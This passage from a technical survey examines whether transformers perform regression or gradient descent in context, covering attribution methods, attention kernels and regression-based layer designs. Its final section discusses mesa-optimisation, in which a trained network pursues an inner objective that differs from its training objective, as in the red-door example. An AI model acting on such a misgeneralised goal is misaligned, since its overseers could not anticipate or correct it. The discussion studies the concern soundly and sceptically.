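r + γ max Q(next choice) − Q(current choice)

Here r is the immediate reward and γ discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a choice valued at 0.2 that brings no reward but leads to a choice worth 1 has an error of 0.7. (The update is not strictly a gradient step on a fixed loss, because its target depends on the learner's own estimates.)

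Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better than a variant that considers only immediate rewards. Demircan and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer to rewrite the layer's state as a sum of a few active features. The feature closest to the TD error, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with it. This is weak evidence, since they picked the best of many features. Setting the feature to zero gave stronger evidence, because Llama then did worse at the task and its choices were less like those of Q-learning. Setting the least correlated feature in the same layer to zero did not make Llama's choices less like those of Q-learning.

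Llama therefore seems to use the feature, though perhaps as a general signal of surprise. Features in these autoencoders are never negative, so a single feature could represent both positive and negative errors only relative to a baseline above zero. In that case, setting the feature to zero might signal a large negative error rather than no error. A stricter test would raise and lower the feature by several amounts and check whether the model's later value estimates shift in proportion.

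### Reading a similarity function from the weights

If an attention head compares inputs through a kernel, its query and key matrices determine that kernel. Their product is a matrix A, and the score between tokens h and h′ is hᵀAh′/√d_k. A researcher can compute A, exponentiate the scores for all pairs of examples, and see which pairs the head treats as similar.

Suppose A is [[2, 0], [0, 0.1]] and the query is (1, 1). The examples (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both have a dot product of zero with the query, but their scores under A are 1.9 and −1.9. Without the √d_k scaling, the first example gets about 45 times as much weight as the second, so this head compares inputs almost entirely by their first coordinate. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that classical kernel smoothing uses only the distance between inputs, whereas attention learns from the labels how to compare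 them. Researchers can therefore use A to see which differences between inputs mattered during training.

This approach has had some success with language models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes work by Han and colleagues, who reconstructed language models' predictions from their attention weights with high accuracy. But the paper notes that nothing in the design of these models enforces a kernel. A researcher should therefore check that the matrix of scores is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Many heads would probably fail, because Saponati and colleagues found that the query-key matrices of next-token models are asymmetric. Even a head that passes may only average labels once, without correcting any errors.

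### Attributing a prediction to examples

Kernel regression predicts a weighted sum of the example labels. In the two-example prompt, where the query's similarities to the examples are 0.8 and 0.3, the weights are 0.87 and −0.13. If the similarities are exponentiated attention scores, softmax attention divides them by their sum, 1.1, to get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The second kernel regression weight is negative because the two examples overlap, and the attention weights don't reflect that overlap. Someone who used the attention weights to explain the prediction would get the direction of the second example's effect wrong.

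*DETAIL* (2024) turns this idea into a procedure for language models:

1. Run the prompt once and record the middle-layer state at the last token before each label.
2. Fit a ridge regression from these states to the labels.
3. For each example, estimate how the regression's loss on a query would change if that example counted for slightly more.

The third step needs the query's correct answer, so the method suits test queries better than live ones. A variant scores each example against itself, which helps find mislabelled examples. Projecting the states onto at most 1,000 random directions makes the calculation about ten times faster for a model with 7 billion parameters.

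One test gave a small transformer a prompt that paired images of handwritten digits with arbitrary letters. Removing the examples with the highest scores reduced accuracy faster than removing those with the lowest. Scores calculated from one language model, Vicuna-7B, also helped improve prompts for ChatGPT, whose internal states were not available. This makes the method more practical but weakens it as evidence about mechanism, because scores that work across models may mostly reflect which examples are typical or mislabelled.

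### Treating an early exit as stronger regularisation

If each layer takes a gradient step, decoding a prediction before the last layer amounts to stopping gradient descent early. The best layer to decode from should then depend on the noise in the labels. In the two-example prompt with δ = 0.5 and true values of 1 and −1, the best depth was three layers for noise of variance 1 and 11 layers for variance 0.1.

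To test this on a trained model, a researcher can fit a decoder to each layer, keep the decoders fixed, and add noise to the prompt's labels. As the noise increases, the best exit should move to earlier layers. Refitting the decoders for each noise level would spoil the test, because a new decoder could rescale the predictions and hide the regularisation.

The choice of score also affects how good early layers look. Rezaei Balef and colleagues found that tabular models already predict well at early layers, but their main measure, ROC-AUC, depends only on how a model ranks the cases. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change it. In the two-example prompt, the first layer predicts 0.25 where the final answer is 1, so the sign is already right but most of the fitting remains. Good early rankings therefore don't show that the later layers are redundant, and someone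 who needs accurate probabilities should check their accuracy before removing those layers.

### Designing layers as regression methods

The reading is on firmer ground in the design of new layers, because designers can build the regression in. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, start from associative memory, the ability to return a stored value when given its key. Storing pairs (k_i, v_i) amounts to finding a function m that minimises

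½ Σ_i γ_i ‖v_i − m(k_i)‖²

A designer has to choose the weights γ_i, the class of functions m, and the method of minimisation. Different choices produce many of the layers in current use.

The table shows what five such layers return after storing the value 1 under the key (1, 0) and then −1 under (0.5, 0.866). A perfect memory would return 1 and −1.

| Layer | Weights on the pairs | Functions | Method | First key | Second key |
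|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Equal | Linear | Exact solution, but ignoring overlap between keys | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gated linear attention | Halved with each new pair | Linear | As above | 0 | −0.75 |
| DeltaNet | Equal | Linear | One gradient step of size 1 per pair | 0.25 | −1 |
| Mesa-layer without a penalty | Equal | Linear | Exact solution | 1 | −1 |
| Softmax attention | Higher for keys near the query | Constant near the query | Exact solution | 0.17 | −0.17 |

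Forgetting hurts in this example, but it helps when old pairs no longer apply, as often happens in text. DeltaNet uses the delta rule. Wang and colleagues show that a later version, Gated DeltaNet, is equivalent to adding a penalty on the size of the stored matrix.

The functional gradient descent account of softmax attention requires similarity to depend on the distance between query and key. A dot product does so only if queries and keys have fixed lengths. Engineers already rescale them to a fixed length in some large transformers because it makes training more stable. The derivation gives another reason to do this, by showing that the rescaled layer is a standard statistical smoother, but it doesn't quite explain the stability.

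The framework also suggests layers that nobody had been using. Softmax attention fits a constant around each query, so the natural next step is to fit a sloping line or plane. This version adapted better than ordinary softmax attention in a small test with no learned parameters, where the data's behaviour changed partway through. Wang and colleagues say it currently needs too many computing resources for all but the smallest problems. The mesa-layer has been developed further, into the *MesaNet* (2025) architecture, which had the best or second-best average score on recall benchmarks in every setting tested.

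Even a good regression method needs suitable key-value pairs. If each token's key is the token before it, a single linear attention layer can look up "Mrs" and return "Dalloway", provided that different tokens have perpendicular vectors. Some recurrent models have a small extra component that pairs each token with the one before it, while transformers can learn to do this in an early attention layer. These designs could succeed even if ordinary transformers don't work by regression, so their success is only weak evidence that ordinary transformers do.

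### What the regression picture leaves out

Kernel regression compares inputs using fixed features, whereas a network's layers can build new ones. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) proves an exact match between attention and kernel ridge regression only for the case where the attention maps stay fixed and training changes just the readout.

Suppose each input has two coordinates, each 1 or −1, and the label is 1 if they are equal and −1 if they differ. With all four cases in the prompt and a dot-product kernel, the first gradient is zero, so adding layers never changes the predictions. If an MLP adds the product of the coordinates as a third coordinate, one gradient step with δ = 0.25 fits every label. A researcher who assumed that every layer used the same kernel would attribute the improvement to the attention layer, even though that layer could not have fit the labels without the coordinate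 the MLP added.

Rezaei Balef and colleagues found that, in tabular models, classifiers trained on an early layer's states worked better on later layers than classifiers trained on later layers worked on early ones, so later layers seem to keep the earlier information and add to it. A commenter on *Gradient descent in activation space: a tale of two papers*, a sceptical review on the forum LessWrong, proposes a stricter test of refinement, in which every layer is decoded with the same lens. The decoding would work only if the layers shared one representation of the prediction.

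The picture also leaves out what the model learned in training. For an input h, the output of an MLP is, apart from a constant, the sum Σ_i max(0, h · a_i + b_i) c_i, where the vectors a_i and c_i and the numbers b_i come from its weights. This resembles a kernel's sum over examples, but the stored patterns come from training rather than the prompt. The LessWrong review gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany, a fact it learned in training.

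When a prompt lists other countries and their capitals before asking for Germany's, an attribution method that covers only those examples would divide the credit for "Berlin" among them, even if the model mainly recalled the answer from training. *DETAIL* avoids this problem in its tests by replacing the labels with meaningless letters, so the model has to learn them from the prompt. Those tests therefore provide little evidence about prompts that mainly trigger recall. A simple precaution is to ask the same question without any examples and attribute to the examples only the difference in the model's output.

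Another risk is expecting layers to correct errors when they only average estimates. For example, an edit to a model might accidentally shift a prediction by 0.2 with three layers still to come. The final shift is about 0.08 if each layer removes a quarter of the remaining error, but it stays at 0.2 if the layers add independent estimates. Rezaei Balef and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeating a single layer severely reduced a language model's performance. Small corrective steps should have tolerated the repetition, so it is safer to measure the effect of an edit than to assume later layers will repair it.

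### Specialised circuits and gradual refinement

Many interpretability researchers describe networks as collections of circuits, in which particular heads and neurons have specialised functions, such as reducing the probability of repeating an earlier word. Averages over whole layers can hide these components. A head that lowers the loss by 3 nats on one token in a thousand improves the average by only 0.003 nats, yet it may be the only part of the model that predicts those tokens correctly. Someone who studies only how much each layer improves predictions on average would probably miss it.

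Rezaei Balef and colleagues say the two views don't compete, and a network can fit both. A good example comes from *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), which trained transformers to predict the next vector in a sequence. In the simplest case, each sequence had its own random matrix, and each vector was that matrix times the previous vector, plus noise. To predict well, the network had to estimate the matrix from the sequence so far.

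The first layer specialised in copying each vector into the position after it, which creates pairs of inputs and labels and is also the first half of an induction head. The later layers improved the prediction. Linear decoders recovered the next vector more accurately with each layer, and also recovered inputs rescaled to make the regression easier. For networks with three and seven layers, the error fell with sequence length almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of an algorithm that rescales the inputs before a gradient step.

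Replacing softmax attention with linear attention in any single layer except the first had little effect when the vectors had enough coordinates. This counts against the idea that the later layers just retrieve the most similar earlier vector, as the second half of an induction head does, because sharp retrieval depends on softmax. The error of retrieval on this task also grows with the number of coordinates, while the error of least squares hardly changes.

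Refinement and circuits can therefore coexist in a model, but this claim is informative only if we specify which parts of the model refine the prediction and which form circuits. Otherwise we can call any steady improvement refinement and any exception a circuit, and no result could count against the claim.

### From inner descent to a learned optimiser

A network that descends a loss of its own might seem to have a goal of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual terms for this concern. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because it doesn't search.

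"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training procedure the base optimiser, and calls a trained network that is itself an optimiser a mesa-optimiser. The objective the network pursues, its mesa-objective, may differ from the one used in training. For example, an agent that learned to reach doors in mazes where every door was red might be seeking red things, and nobody would notice until it met a blue door.

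Von Oswald and colleagues adopted the term "mesa-optimizer" to emphasise that their networks acquired the algorithm through training. There is a reasonable case for this usage, since Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers because these algorithms search through possible parameters. Hubinger and colleagues also name networks trained to learn new tasks as the closest existing systems to mesa-optimisers. The commenter davidad called the group's earlier regression study "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice", as quoted in a forum post about that study, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*.

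The later study is better evidence in one respect, because its networks learned only to predict the next vector, without labelled examples. But every sequence had a new matrix, so memorising one could not work and the task still required learning from the sequence. Von Oswald and colleagues call the result a toy model of mesa-optimisation. In a talk that December, *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, von Oswald (2023) said that they didn't really study the hypothesis in language models.

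In the same forum post, nostalgebraist objects that a program should count as an optimiser only if it could adapt to a different objective. Otherwise every program would count, because any program can be said to optimise for doing whatever it does. The regression networks have the gradient of the squared loss built into their weights, and no part of them computes gradients of other functions.

If a prompt gives one input three times, with labels 0, 0 and 3, squared loss is lowest at a prediction of 1, the mean, and absolute loss is lowest at 0, the median. The exact construction approaches 1 for any suitable step size. To approach 0 instead, it would need to use the sign of each error as its value, so its layers would have to perform different computations. Changing the labels changes the prediction it approaches without changing the weights, but the same weights can't switch to a different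 loss. Whether the construction meets the definition depends on how much an "explicitly represented" objective has to include.

Even if a model that minimises a regression loss on its prompt meets the definition, this is little evidence about its goals. The model searches over predictors and scores them by how well they fit labels already in the prompt. The search doesn't evaluate what a prediction would cause in the world, and it starts again with each prompt. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about objectives that generalise to the real world, and they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

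The two objectives can still differ slightly in these networks. When von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained networks a regression prompt in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, the first layer paired every item with the next, including y₁ with x₂. The networks kept predicting each item from the one before, although the new task only required predicting labels from inputs. The false pairs made the error rise briefly before it fell. As with the red doors, an inner objective that suited the training data carried over to a task where it was slightly wrong, but the only consequence was less accurate predictions.

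Llama's behaviour in the reinforcement learning tasks is closer to the original concern, since value estimates rank actions by their future rewards. But the objective came from the researchers, who supplied the rewards in the prompt and told the model to maximise them. *What is inner alignment?* treats learned optimisers and learned goals as separate things that may emerge together and then generalise in unintended ways. Its example of a learned optimiser is a language model that reasons step by step about an optimisation problem described in words. That search happens over many generated tokens, so it could occur whether or not the layers perform gradient descent.

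More recent work often uses the vocabulary of mesa-optimisation without the concern about goals. *When Context Sticks* treats a transformer as a learned optimiser to measure how well it adapts when the examples in a prompt change partway through, and *MesaNet* is named after a layer that solves least squares. Readers should therefore check what a paper means by "mesa-optimisation" before citing it as evidence that a model has goals. Such evidence would have to come from experiments like the one with the doors, in which two objectives that agreed during training favour different actions.
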